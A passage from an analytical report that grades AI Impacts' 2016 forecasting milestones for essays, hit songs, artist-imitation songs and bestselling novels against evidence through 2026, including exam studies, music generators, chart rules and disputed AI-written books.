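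Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024), in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, tested whether markers notice AI-written exam answers in practice. They submitted answers written entirely by GPT-4 to unsupervised exams in five modules of a psychology degree at the University of Reading. The markers, who didn't know about the experiment, raised no concern about 94% of the submissions and on average gave them marks half a grade boundary above the real students'. GPT-4's answers got lower marks than the students' only in the final-year module.

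This study is the most realistic test of whether an essay can get good marks without arousing suspicion. It is less useful for judging the milestone, because the subject was psychology rather than history and the study measured whether busy markers would notice and report a problem, while the milestone refers to detection by software.

### Does the wording cover AI-text detectors?

The argument for counting AI-text detectors as plagiarism detectors is that teachers use both to find out whether students did their own work. Turnitin now sells both. A teacher today who heard that an essay "passes plagiarism detectors" might well assume that it passes both.

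The case against counting AI-text detectors as plagiarism detectors is stronger. Plagiarism means passing off someone else's work as one's own, and the programs that respondents knew in 2016 could only find copied text. The requirement was there to stop a program from meeting the milestone by handing in a good essay it had found on the web. An AI-text detector doesn't help with that, since an essay can be entirely new and still look machine-written.

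The survey's other milestones support the same interpretation. For reading aloud, an expert listener must not be able to tell the recording from a voice actor's, and one of the song milestones has a similar condition. The essay milestone has no such condition, though the organisers evidently knew how to set one.

Including AI-text detectors would also make the milestone unstable. Essays that got past the weak detectors of early 2023 might fail against Pangram, so the milestone could be met one year and unmet two years later even if the essays were equally good. Even with detectors included, a leading lab could probably meet the milestone. In 2024 Charlotte Nicks and colleagues showed that developers can fairly easily train a model to write text that a given detector misses, and the survey's definition allows a lab a year of work.

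### Why two graders disagreed

Levermore marked the essay milestone as unmet in early 2023, while Alexander dated it to 2023. They disagreed less than this suggests.

Levermore counted only public achievements. He thought that if a high-school essay written entirely by ChatGPT had received high marks, someone would have publicised it by then, and he couldn't find a case. He did find a university essay on social policy that had received 53%, and a high-school teacher who had given two ChatGPT history essays 9 out of 20 or less. The New York Times had reported that a student at Northern Michigan University confessed to using ChatGPT for the best paper in a philosophy class, but Levermore set this aside because the student might have written part of it. The Durham result would have been better evidence that ChatGPT could do the task, although it came from a university.

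Levermore's verdict also depended on his cutoff date. He agreed with a reader that Microsoft's new Bing chatbot could write a good enough essay, but he didn't change his table because he considered the chatbot too recent. He later said that GPT-4 probably met the milestone too. Changing the verdict would barely have changed his overall score for the survey. Alexander's date is 2023, which includes GPT-4's release in March. He also wrote that AI had started writing high-school essays in 2022, so he presumably chose the later date because the essays weren't good enough for high grades until then.

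On the lenient reading, the milestone was met in March 2023, about three years before the aggregate date. By then GPT-3 had earned first-class marks on short history essays and passed two plagiarism checkers, and GPT-4 had reached the top grade in AP US history. These results make it more likely than not that a leading lab could have met the description within a year, even though the first ChatGPT's results in history were only middling. The milestone was still met at the ten-year mark.

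On the strict reading, the milestone had not been met by mid-2026. No published test appears to have had teachers give high grades to a model's high-school history essays and also run the same essays through a plagiarism checker. If a university module counts in place of a high-school class, the milestone could be considered met in December 2022, when Yeadon's team published results for both tests.

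## Composing a top-40 song or a new song by a known artist

Two of the survey's milestones concern recorded music. The first requires a system to compose a song "good enough to reach the US Top 40" and output the complete song as an audio file. The second requires a song that experienced listeners can't distinguish from a new one by a particular artist (AI Impacts' example is Taylor Swift). The aggregate forecast for both was 2027, 11.4 and 10.8 years from the survey, respectively. Levermore judged both unmet in February 2023, before the public could use Suno and Udio, the two best-known music generators.

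### From a prompt to a recording

A user of Suno or Udio types a description, such as "slow country song about a broken truck", and within a minute or two gets a track with instruments and singing. The user can also supply lyrics, or upload a recording for the software to build on. Suno opened its website in December 2023. Udio, founded by former Google DeepMind researchers, followed in April 2024. Neither company has explained its system in detail, but published research models show how such a system can work.

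The first step is to compress the audio. A digital recording stores tens of thousands of numbers per second, too many to predict one at a time. Researchers therefore train one neural network to convert sound into a much shorter sequence of codes, called tokens, and another to convert the tokens back into sound. MusicGen, which Meta released in 2023, uses 50 time steps per second with four tokens in each, so a three-minute song becomes 36,000 tokens instead of about 5.8 million numbers.

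MusicGen then uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict each token from the user's prompt and the tokens before it. If $x$ is the prompt and $a_1, \dots, a_T$ are the audio tokens, the probability of a whole recording is

$$P(a_1, \dots, a_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, x)$$

A language model writes text the same way, using pieces of words instead of pieces of sound. The software picks each token at random according to these probabilities, so the same prompt gives a different song every time. Other systems use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until music remains.

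An ordinary language model can write the lyrics. In its early days, Suno used ChatGPT to write them for users who had none. A music model then has to sing them. MusicGen can't, because Meta trained it on music without vocals. YuE, an open model from 2025, turns lyrics into songs of up to five minutes, predicting the voice and the accompaniment as two parallel streams of tokens.

Before Suno existed, OpenAI's Jukebox could generate songs with singing in the style of a named artist. But in 2020 its sound was noisy, and one minute of music took about nine hours to produce. Faster generation matters for these milestones because it lets people choose the best of many songs. According to Music Times' *How AI-Generated Songs Are Changing the Music Landscape and Challenging Musicians* (2026), Suno said in a pitch deck that it generated 7 million songs a day. If only one in 100 million were good enough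 to be a hit, Suno would still make one about every two weeks, though someone would have to find it.

### How Billboard ranks songs

"US Top 40" most naturally means the first 40 places on the Hot 100, Billboard magazine's weekly ranking of songs in the United States. The Hot 100 combines streams, radio audience and sales, using data from the company Luminate. A stream by a paying subscriber counts for more than a free one.

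Radio and streaming dominate the charts. HeadTopics' *Choosin Texas by Ella Langley Hits Record 26th No. 1 Week* (2026) reports that the top song in one week of autumn 2026 had 19.2 million streams, a radio audience of 57.8 million and only 3,000 sales.

Some of Billboard's smaller charts count only sales. In November 2025 "Walk My Walk", by an apparently AI-generated act called Breaking Rust, reached No. 1 on one of them, Country Digital Song Sales. AI Musicpreneur, a site for people who make music with AI, estimates that it sold roughly 3,000 copies that week. At around a dollar per download, anyone could buy that position for a few thousand dollars. About a thousand sales are enough to appear on the chart, according to ArtistDirect's *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music* (2026).

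Breaking Rust's streams give a better idea of its popularity. Thubron reports in *This AI country singer just became Billboard's number one* that the act entered Billboard's Emerging Artists chart with 1.6 million US streams, about a twelfth of what Langley's song got in a week. Apple's iTunes chart, which "Celebrate Me" by the AI act IngaRose topped in April 2026, also counts only purchases.

Billboard's rules also affect how hard it is to reach No. 40. Alabama Public Radio's *After months of the same songs on the Hot 100* (2025) explains that Billboard tightened its limits on old songs in October 2025. A song now leaves the chart if it falls below No. 25 after 26 weeks, or below No. 50 after 20 weeks, with some exceptions. This makes room for newer songs. Reaching the Top 40 became harder in 2026 for songs that spread mainly on YouTube, because YouTube had withdrawn its data. Engadget's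 *YouTube will once again be part of Billboard chart calculations in 2027* (2026) reports that YouTube objected to how little free streams counted, and that it will return in January 2027.

### Songs that software made or helped to make

The table lists the best-known cases. Pulse Nigeria's *AI-generated song tops global iTunes chart* (2026) gives the chart places of Xania Monet and IngaRose, and Music Business Worldwide's *Luminate launches AI music identification framework* gives that of the Australian cover.

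| Song | Highest documented place | What software did | What people did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Heart on My Sleeve", April 2023 | None | Changed the vocals into imitations of Drake and The Weeknd | Wrote, performed and produced the song |
| "Verknallt in einen Talahon", August 2024 | No. 48 on the German singles chart | Made the music and vocals (Udio) | Wrote the lyrics |
| "Let Go, Let God" by Xania Monet, 2025 | No. 21 on Billboard's Hot Gospel Songs | Made the music and vocals (Suno) | Wrote the lyrics |
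| "Walk My Walk" by Breaking Rust, November 2025 | No. 1 on Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales | Made the vocals and probably the rest | Unknown |
| "I Run" by Haven, November 2025 | None for the original version | Changed a man's singing into a woman's (Suno) | Wrote, sang and produced the song |
| "Celebrate Me" by IngaRose, April 2026 | No. 1 on US iTunes | Reportedly generated the song | Unknown |
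| "Like a Prayer", Josh Fawaz's cover, May 2026 | No. 2 on the chart of Australian singles | Made the vocals and drums | Wrote the original in the 1980s, produced the cover |
| "Rubberz" by Fenix Flexin, summer 2026 | No. 58 on the Hot 100 | Apparently made the recording (Treblo) | Disputed |

In most of these cases, a person did work that the milestone requires the system to do. An anonymous producer called Ghostwriter wrote and sang "Heart on My Sleeve", then used software to replace his voice with imitations of famous voices, including Drake's. Millions of people heard the song on social media before Universal Music, Drake's label, had streaming services take it down.

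Xania Monet is closer to the milestone, because Suno makes everything except the lyrics, which are by Telisha Jones, a poet from Mississippi. A grader could reasonably decide that "compose a song" in the milestone's description includes writing the lyrics. The gap is small, though, since a language model could have written them. Breaking Rust is harder to classify. TRT World's *AI-generated country song tops US digital sales chart* reports that the credits for "Walk My Walk" list a songwriter, Aubierre Rivaldo Taylor, who otherwise appears only in connection with another AI music project.

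Fawaz's cover is of a song that was already a worldwide hit in 1989, so its success reveals little about machine composition. The chart it appeared on was also narrower than some reports implied, since it ranks only Australian acts. Mint's *Australia bans largely AI-generated songs from official music charts* reports more than 48 million Spotify streams for the cover, which at least shows that artificial vocals don't stop people from listening.

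AI also helped make the Beatles' "Now and Then", which reached No. 7 on the Hot 100 in 2023. The surviving Beatles used machine learning to separate John Lennon's voice from the piano on an old demo tape. The song doesn't meet the milestone, because Lennon wrote and sang it and the software only cleaned up the tape.

### "Rubberz"

The strongest candidate so far is "Rubberz", a synth-pop song that the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin released on 5 June 2026. POW's *Did Fenix Flexin Make the Song of the Summer—Or Did AI?* (2026) describes it as street-rap lyrics over British new wave, sung in something like an English accent. By early August it had risen to No. 58 on the Hot 100, and Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Seemingly Confirmed As AI-Generated By Treblo Exec* (2026) called it the first AI-generated song on that chart.

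Fenix Flexin and his producer, Purps on the Beat, denied that the song was AI-generated, but there is evidence that it was. The hip-hop producer Medasin used Treblo, a generator formerly called Sonauto, to reproduce the vocal style and found that it reused phrases from the song's lyrics. An early snippet of the song also had "Sonauto" in its filename. When Fenix Flexin published the separate instrument and vocal tracks as proof of his own work, Medasin showed that software can extract such tracks from any finished recording.

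Treblo then released a tool to detect output from its model. Stereogum uploaded the song and got the result "Very likely Treblo". The company claims a false-positive rate below 1 in 10,000, and its co-founder said that someone appeared to have used its model for the song. Treblo benefits from the publicity, so its claims aren't ideal evidence, but Medasin had independently reached the same conclusion.

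None of this shows how much a person contributed. The musicians who spoke to POW all thought that Fenix Flexin had used AI, but disagreed about how much. A detector that recognises Treblo's sound would not reveal whether someone had written part of the lyrics, generated hundreds of versions or edited the result. Someone also had to choose this track and release it under the name of a rapper who already had an audience.

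### What a chart place measures

A song's popularity depends partly on its quality and partly on luck. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment in which more than 14,000 people could listen to and download 48 songs by unknown bands. The researchers split some participants into eight groups and showed them how often earlier members of their own group had downloaded each song. The groups ended up with quite different hits. Songs that did very well among people who saw no download counts seldom failed in the eight groups, but the popularity of average songs varied widely from group to group.

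The same probably holds for machine-made songs. "Rubberz" reached No. 58, which shows that it was good enough to spread in favourable circumstances, including a known performer and a public argument about its origin. Some people surely played it to decide for themselves whether it was AI. This help weakens the evidence, but the chart position still counts, because human hits also depend on famous names and arguments and the milestone doesn't exclude such help.

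The French streaming service Deezer said in June 2025 that AI-generated music made up about 0.5% of its streams, and that seven in ten of those streams were fraudulent, according to Thubron. Fraudsters typically use automated accounts to play their own tracks and collect royalties. By June 2026 Deezer was receiving close to 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. Almost none of these can be hits, but the people uploading them mostly aren't trying to make the best song they can, so the tracks are weak evidence of how good a song a lab could make.

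Failing to reach the chart is even weaker evidence. No leading lab appears to have tried to make a hit, and the obstacles for AI songs have grown. "I Run" was about to enter the British and American charts in November 2025 when streaming services removed it, after industry bodies complained that it impersonated another artist. A new version with a human singer charted in Britain. Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) reports that, starting in September 2026, Spotify excludes what it calls AI Personas from all its recommendations, so listeners will find their music only by following or searching for them.

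Chart companies have also changed their rules. Sweden excluded an AI-created song from its chart in early 2026. That July the three largest record companies and several independent ones proposed that charts accept only songs that are substantially human-made, use only authorised AI tools and raise no concerns about manipulation. Australia's chart adopted these principles in August. Fortune (2026) reports that people must now have written the song and performed the lead vocal and primary instruments, which rules out Fawaz's cover. Billboard has so far promised only to identify and label songs that use AI, so a machine-made song can still enter the Hot 100 and the milestone remains testable.

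Someone may also have had a machine-made hit without admitting it. Luminate (2026) can flag AI-generated recordings, but warns that an unlabelled song isn't necessarily human-made, because it hasn't checked its whole database. This detection covers only the sound. Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026) criticizes the new rules for ignoring AI-assisted writing, which nobody can verify. A song that a model wrote and a person sang wouldn't meet the survey's milestone anyway, which requires the system to output the audio.

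### Can listeners recognise machine-made music?

The second milestone has to be judged by a listening test rather than by chart position. In the most widely quoted test, Deezer and the polling company Ipsos played three tracks to 9,000 people in eight countries in late 2025 and asked whether each was fully AI-generated. Music Times reports that 97% could not tell the difference.

That figure sounds as if people were wrong 97% of the time, but it seems to count everyone who failed to classify all three tracks correctly. Someone who guessed each time would succeed with probability

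$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 = 12.5\%$$

Only 3% succeeded, fewer than guessing would produce, which could happen if most participants assumed that people had made all the tracks. The result shows that typical listeners don't notice AI music in a short test, but it doesn't measure accuracy per song, and three tracks are too few to represent either AI or human music. Deezer has its own detection tool, so it has some interest in showing that people need one.

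Flavio Figueiredo and colleagues in Brazil ran a more careful experiment in 2025. They played people pairs of songs, one by a human and one that a Suno user had posted, and asked which was the AI song. When the songs were paired at random, listeners did little better than chance. When the songs were similar in style, listeners identified the AI song about two-thirds of the time. The listeners' comments mostly mentioned the vocals and technical flaws in the sound.

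Listeners spot a machine-made song more easily when the alternative is a similar human one, and the Taylor Swift milestone makes the two as similar as possible by testing against a particular artist's real songs. The milestone's listeners are also experienced, while those in the Deezer and Ipsos survey were members of the public. On the other hand, songs that ordinary users posted aren't the best that a lab could make with a year of work.

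### Sounding like one artist

A song can sound human without sounding like Taylor Swift. To pass as hers, it needs her voice and the melodies, lyrics and production she might have chosen. The experiments with spoken voice clones suggest that the voice is the easier part. Her fans know hundreds of her songs and would notice an uncharacteristic rhyme.

Few researchers have tested whether software can imitate a composer. One early example appeared a few months after the survey. In December 2016 Gaëtan Hadjeres and François Pachet, working in Paris, described DeepBach, a neural network that harmonises hymn tunes in the style of Johann Sebastian Bach. They played short extracts to more than 1,200 people, including many musicians. Listeners attributed the machine's versions to Bach about half the time and Bach's own about three-quarters of the time. With equal numbers of each, they would have been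 right in about

$$\frac{75\% + 50\%}{2} = 62.5\%$$

of cases. This was impressive for 2016, but the task was much easier than the milestone. The extracts were short and instrumental, the style follows strict rules, and DeepBach had a melody to start from.

For modern singers, the best evidence comes from real cases in which listeners were deceived. In 2023 a scammer sold fake songs to collectors as unreleased Frank Ocean recordings, for about 13,000 Canadian dollars. Such collectors are the kind of experienced listeners the milestone describes, and they risked their own money. Again, software supplied only the voice, and a person wrote the music. Many listeners also mistook the singer of "I Run" for Jorja Smith. Neither case was a controlled test, and no one recorded how many listeners had doubts but said nothing.

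A proper test would also be awkward to organise. Fans already know Swift's released songs, so researchers would need unheard ones from Swift or her label. Alternatively, on the morning of an album's release, they could recruit fans who haven't yet heard it and mix its songs with machine-made ones. Suno and Udio try to block requests for named artists, so commercial music generators are of little help. Legal risk doesn't count against feasibility, but it probably helps explain the lack of published attempts.

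### Verdicts on the two songs

If the Top 40 milestone requires a song to chart, it was unmet in mid-2026. No machine-made song appears to have reached the Top 40, and the origin of the one that came closest is still in dispute. The milestone's wording is "good enough to reach", so a song might qualify without charting, but a chart place is the only public proof available, as a place on the bestseller list is for the survey's novel milestone.

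On the lenient reading, the milestone was met at the ten-year mark, although the evidence arrived slightly afterwards. "Rubberz" came out in June 2026 and had reached No. 58 by early August. A small company's software probably made most of it. Given a year, a leading lab could build a better model, generate millions of songs and test them on listeners, which would probably be enough to get from No. 58 to No. 40. The ten-year mark is more than a year before the aggregate date, and respondents who got the fixed-years form had given the milestone only a 27.5% chance by then. The verdict depends on one song, and a grader who thinks Fenix Flexin's fans or the controversy explain its chart position could reasonably wait before counting the milestone as met.

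On the strict reading, the known-artist milestone was also unmet in mid-2026, because nobody had published a blind test in which experienced listeners compared machine-made songs with new songs by the imitated artist.

On the lenient reading, the known-artist milestone was met by November 2025, about a year and a half before the aggregate forecast date. By then collectors had paid for fake Frank Ocean songs, listeners had mistaken Suno's vocals for Jorja Smith's, and most of the public could not pick out fully machine-made songs. A lab could combine these abilities for an artist of its choice, since the milestone's description doesn't require the artist to be Taylor Swift. The songwriting is in doubt because people wrote the Frank Ocean and Jorja Smith songs. The fixed-years respondents gave this milestone a 60% chance by 2026, about twice their figure for the Top 40 song.

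## Writing a bestselling novel

The survey's last creative milestone is writing a short story or novel that could make the New York Times bestseller list. Its aggregate date of 2049 is 16 years after the next-latest date for a language or creative task. Respondents who got the fixed-years form gave it a median 1% chance by 2026, 25% by 2036 and 62.5% by 2066. The 1% is the lowest ten-year figure for any of the 32 milestones, compared with 5% for publishable mathematical theorems.

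The question was about feasibility, so the 1% is the median respondent's probability that at least one of the best-resourced labs could produce such a book in mid-2026 with a year's work. Sales matter only as the standard of quality. Among respondents given the other form, the median put a higher 10% chance at ten years. If the 27 respondents split evenly between the forms, each figure comes from about 13 people.

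### How a book gets on the list

The New York Times ranks books by how many copies they sell in a week, from Sunday to Saturday. According to an Esquire article excerpted by beSpacific, its figures come from tens of thousands of shops and online retailers, whose names it keeps secret so that nobody can target them. Slate reported in 2004 that the ranking ignores price and that the Times gave booksellers a form with titles already listed.

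Accounts differ on how much editors decide which books make the New York Times bestseller list. Laura McGrath, who teaches the history of the bestseller at Temple University, claims in The Hustle's *the murky math of the new york times bestsellers list* that the Times tracks only books its staff have selected in advance, and that publishers lobby to have their titles included. The Times describes the process as a consistent analysis of retailers' reports, according to HowStuffWorks' *The Non-science Behind The New York Times Best Sellers List*.

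Authors have long tried to buy their way onto the New York Times bestseller list. *Here's how the NYT crafts bestseller lists* (Horowitz-Ghazi, 2026) describes how the novelist Jacqueline Susann worked out in the 1960s which shops reported sales to the Times, then sent her readers there and bought copies herself. In 1995 it emerged that a business book's authors had hired a firm to buy copies in bulk. That year the Times began printing a dagger beside titles with suspicious bulk sales.

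Honest sales also depend on more than the text. In April 2013 a crime novel called *The Cuckoo's Calling* came out under the name of an unknown author, Robert Galbraith. It had sold about 1,500 hardbacks in Britain by July, when a newspaper revealed that J. K. Rowling had written it. Within weeks it was at the top of the Times list. The text hadn't changed, so it had been good enough to make the list all along, but a grader who looked only at the first three months of sales would have concluded otherwise.

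A place on the bestseller list is therefore as imperfect a test of a novel as a chart place is of a song. People in publishing usually guess that selling 5,000 to 10,000 copies in a week will put a new hardback novel on the list, depending on the season.

Allowing short stories makes the milestone hardly any easier. The Times ranks books, and most stories first appear in magazines or on websites, so a single story can't normally reach the list. A collection could, but the system would have to write all of it.

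### Blind comparisons of short passages

Language models did poorly at first. In 2023, Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues had creative-writing experts apply 14 tests, covering qualities such as pacing and character depth, to short stories from the New Yorker and to stories that language models had written from the same plots. The New Yorker stories passed three to ten times as many tests.

Two years later, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) ran a larger comparison, reported in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They recruited 28 writers from leading Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes, the usual graduate training for American fiction writers. The writers and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 prize-winning authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The 28 writers, who never judged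 their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public then compared pairs of passages, one human and one machine, without knowing which was which. They chose the better written passage and, in a separate task, the one closer to the author's style.

In one setup, the models got the same instructions as the writers, with 20 sample passages and a description of the author's style. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

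Chakrabarty and colleagues report odds ratios, which are easy to misread. Theirs compare the odds that a reader picks the machine's passage with the odds that the reader picks the human's. If $p$ is the machine's share of wins, then

$$\text{OR} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2, \qquad p = \frac{\sqrt{\text{OR}}}{1+\sqrt{\text{OR}}}$$

MFA-trained readers preferred human writing to that of prompted models, with an odds ratio of 0.13, which the paper calls an eight-fold preference. This means they chose the model's writing about 27% of the time. The table converts the other ratios in the same way.

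| Readers | Question | Machine's wins, prompted models | Machine's wins, fine-tuned models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MFA-trained | Better written | 27% | 58% |
| MFA-trained | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General public | Better written | 57% | 70% |
| General public | Closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

Lay readers preferred the prompted models' prose to the humans', while expert readers clearly preferred the humans'. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the models' prose, though the experts' preference on quality was slight, with an uncertainty range of about 52% to 63%. The fine-tuned models won more than half of the quality comparisons for 28 of the 30 authors.

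Fine-tuning seems to have worked by removing habits that trained readers disliked, such as clichés. Pangram, the AI-text detector that did best in tests on essays, flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

For a bestseller, the public's opinion matters more than the experts'. In a much larger test, a New York Times quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, more than 86,000 readers compared human and machine passages, and a majority (54%) also preferred the machine's.

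But the 2025 study tested only prose, not storytelling. Writers and models received a detailed description of what happened in a real passage by the author, so neither had to invent the events. The human competitors were talented students paid $75 a passage, and bestselling novelists might have done better. Members of the public also agreed with each other barely more than they would by chance (0.08 to 0.12 for quality, where 1 is perfect agreement). Their average preference is weak evidence of whether any group of readers would love a book enough to finish it and tell their friends, which is how many novels reach the bestseller list.

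### From a passage to a whole book

A novel of 90,000 words is as long as 200 of these passages. Each passage has to agree with all the others about who knows what, who is dead and what colour the car is. With $n$ passages, the number of pairs that could contradict each other is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} = \frac{200 \times 199}{2} = 19{,}900$$

The two items in most pairs are unrelated, but the number of pairs still grows with the square of the book's length. A writer also has to introduce things early that matter later, and keep the middle of the book interesting.

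Language models in 2024 had trouble keeping track of a whole novel even when they were only reading it. Marzena Karpinska and colleagues wrote 1,001 pairs of claims about recent novels, one true and one false, and gave models the full text. GPT-4o judged both claims correctly for 56% of the pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. Models have since become much better at handling long inputs. Chakrabarty and colleagues, who also studied models from 2024, thought that a model could not yet balance plot, theme and quality over thousands of words on its own, but that models would eventually be able to.

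Some faults that go unnoticed in a short passage become obvious over a whole book. *Shy Girl*, a horror novel that many readers believe a model wrote, contains "sharp" or "sharply" 159 times in 247 pages, according to The Week's *When bots write books*. Dorn (2026), in *Publishers don't know how to deal with AI*, counts more than 180 uses of "sharp". At either rate, the word would appear about once in a 450-word passage, and nobody would notice.

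Models also repeat themselves from one story to the next. Weijia Xu and colleagues at Microsoft had GPT-4 write 100 continuations of a very short Kafka story in which a lost man asks a policeman the way. In half of them the policeman told him to take the second left, and in 16 he mentioned a bakery. Will Oremus noted in The Atlantic that a suspicious number of the low-quality new books in the Kindle store have main characters with the same names, according to Annabaa's Arabic translation, *أول رواية مكتوبة بالذكاء الاصطناعي تدخل قوائم الأكثر مبيعًا؟*. Repetition across stories matters less for the milestone than consistency does, because a lab needs only one successful book, though it would matter if readers had already met the same plot several times.

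The most extensive experience of writing whole books with language models comes from a South African romance writer who uses the pen name Coral Hart. iAfrica's *South African Author Says She Has Published 370 AI-Assisted Novels* reports her unverified claim to have sold over a million copies since February 2025. Hart mainly uses Anthropic's Claude. When she started, the models could write only a paragraph at a time, and now they can draft a novel in one go. She still plans the characters and chapters herself, and she says that first drafts "aren't good". Models edit the drafts over several rounds, and then a human proofreader rewrites parts.

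If Hart's figures are right, her books have sold an average of about 2,700 copies each. One reached Amazon's top 100. She writes mostly for small groups of readers and has cut her advertising spending, so the average is a poor guide to what a lab could do with a single book, but it doesn't suggest that this method often produces bestsellers.

### Published fiction with machine-written text

The clearest cases are books whose authors disclosed how they used language models. In 2023 the Canadian writer Stephen Marche published a murder mystery novella, *Death of an Author*, and said about 95% of its words came from language models. He devised the plot and assembled the output. Rie Qudan won the Akutagawa Prize, Japan's best-known award for new writers, in January 2024 for *Tokyo Sympathy Tower*. She said about 5% of the text came from ChatGPT, which she used to write a chatbot's replies in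 the story.

In most of the prominent cases since then, the author has denied using AI to write the book. The table lists four novels from 2025 and 2026.

| Novel | Commercial success | Evidence of machine-written text | What publishers or agents did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Shy Girl* by Mia Ballard | Top of Amazon's horror chart | 78% of the text, according to Pangram | Hachette stopped selling the British edition and cancelled the American one |
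| *Daggermouth* by H. M. Wolfe | Months on USA Today's bestseller list | 60%, according to Pangram | Simon & Schuster published it |
| *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body* by Jerry Falade | Sold for more than $2 million after 14 publishers bid | Share unknown | His agents withdrew it before publication |
| *C'était ça ou mourir* by Thélyson Orélien | Bestselling novel in France in late September 2026 | Detector results from an anonymous account, and markers in file metadata | Boréal dropped the author in Canada, and Rowohlt cancelled the German edition |

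Ballard self-published *Shy Girl* in February 2025, and Wildfire, a British imprint of Hachette, released it that November. Editors at two imprints had accepted it. The Week's *Shy Girl and the 'uncertain new era' of AI books* reports that Ballard blames an editor for the disputed passages. Futurism's *Novel Pulled From Shelves After Author Is Accused of Using AI* reports that the book had sold 1,800 print copies in Britain before Hachette withdrew it. That is far too few for a national bestseller list, so the case is better evidence about editors than about sales.

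If a model wrote any of Falade's novel, the book is also evidence about editors. Substack's *An author's $2 million book deal was pulled over suspected AI use* quotes an email in which his representatives said they could no longer authenticate how the manuscript had evolved. Falade says he used AI only for research. He has published messages about the book from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and points out that in one year three Black authors have had major deals cancelled or disrupted over such suspicions.

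The most relevant case is *Daggermouth*, which Wolfe first published as a Kindle e-book. Simon & Schuster paid a seven-figure sum for it and a sequel in February 2026. Researchers then ran Pangram on more than 14,000 randomly chosen Kindle books and found that one in five contained more than 25% machine-written text. *Daggermouth* was the most popular of the thousands of self-published books in which they found substantial machine-written text. It sold well enough to spend months on USA Today's list, but that list ranks 150 books of all kinds together, while each of the Times's weekly fiction lists has about 15 places.

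Orélien's novel about a Haitian migrant came out in August 2026, won a prize from the bookseller Fnac and was in the running for the Goncourt, France's top literary award. 1news.az's *Роман обвиненного в использовании ИИ писателя лидирует в продажах* reports that it sold 18,254 printed copies in France in the last full week of September, up from 12,506 the week before. Sales like that would probably put a novel on the Times list, even though the American market is much larger. But the rise followed an anonymous accusation that a model had written the book, and some buyers wanted to judge for themselves, Kommersant's *Нейросеть на главной полке* reports. The Goncourt academy removed the novel from its list.

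Orélien denies using AI, and his French publisher, Grasset, has supported him. Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author* (2026) reports that Boréal's outside experts found traces of AI-related markers in some files, but that Boréal could not establish how he had used AI and thought there might never be a definite answer. Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026) reports that Rowohlt still cited undisclosed use of AI when it cancelled its edition.

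Two other accusations from 2026 are less certain. Critics suspected that a model had written a story that won a prize from the literary magazine Granta. Bransford (2026), in *A literary A.I. scandal arrives (This week in books)*, says that nobody had proof and finds it more interesting to ask why such a badly written story won. In November an agent reportedly dropped *Wild Horse Country* by Kathryn O'Connor Mertens. She says she has drafts and handwritten notes to show that she wrote it, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*.

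Detector scores can't settle these disputes. Pangram's developer claims one false alarm in 10,000 texts, but other tools are less reliable. When Antonio Bricio, an aspiring novelist, put his manuscript through Originality.ai, it reported 100% confidence that a machine had written it. After he deleted a few sentences, it reported 100% confidence that a human had. Even an accurate score only estimates how much of the final wording came from a model. A person who drafted a novel and had a chatbot polish every page might score as high as one who typed a single prompt. Detectors are also likely to miss some machine-written text, since Pangram missed almost all of the fine-tuned passages in the 2025 study, so a machine-written book could already have been on the Times list undetected.

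Authors have good reasons not to disclose that they used AI. They can lose a contract by disclosing it, and Hart advises other writers not to. American copyright law also doesn't protect purely machine-generated text, so a publisher that openly released a machine's novel could not stop others from copying it. The Week reports that human authors still dominate the book charts, although a National Bureau of Economic Research study found machine-written text in about half of the books published in 2025 and sold on Amazon.

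### Has the milestone been met?

On the strict reading, the milestone had not been met by mid-2026. No book that a model is known to have written appears to have reached the Times list. *Daggermouth* making the list would not be enough, because its Pangram score of 60% does not show who devised the story or how much a person wrote or rewrote.

On the lenient reading, the novel milestone was also unmet, but only narrowly. The public prefers machine prose in short passages, and a leading lab could have generated thousands of novels, tested them on readers and released the best. But every successful book in which people have found machine-written text had a human author whose contribution is unknown, and Hart says unedited drafts are poor, though she has every reason to praise her method. The evidence for the Top 40 song was stronger because software apparently made the whole recording of "Rubberz".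 A grader who trusts Pangram's score for *Daggermouth* and assumes that Wolfe did little more than give instructions could reasonably call the novel milestone met too.

The outcome is consistent with the 1% forecast, but the evidence suggests that the chance a lab could have done it was much closer to 50% than to 1%.

Dated drafts, chat logs or other records of how *Daggermouth* was written could change the lenient verdict. If they showed that a model had written most of the text from a short outline, the milestone would count as met by the first half of 2026. The case for feasibility would lose its best commercial evidence if Wolfe turned out to have written the book herself.

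A more informative experiment would give several hundred readers a complete novel each, either a model's unedited work or a recent bestseller by an author they don't know, and record how many finish it and how many would recommend it. If the model's novels did as well as the bestsellers, the lenient verdict would change. The strict verdict would change only if a lab or publisher documented that a model had written a book and the book then made the bestseller list.

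## Why graders can disagree about the same milestone

The strict and lenient readings give different verdicts on eight of the thirteen language and creative milestones, which is a lot for a list that AI Impacts describes as "relatively well specified". On both readings, systems had met the milestones for transcription and unsettled questions by mid-2026, but not those for the newly discovered language, phone banking or the novel.

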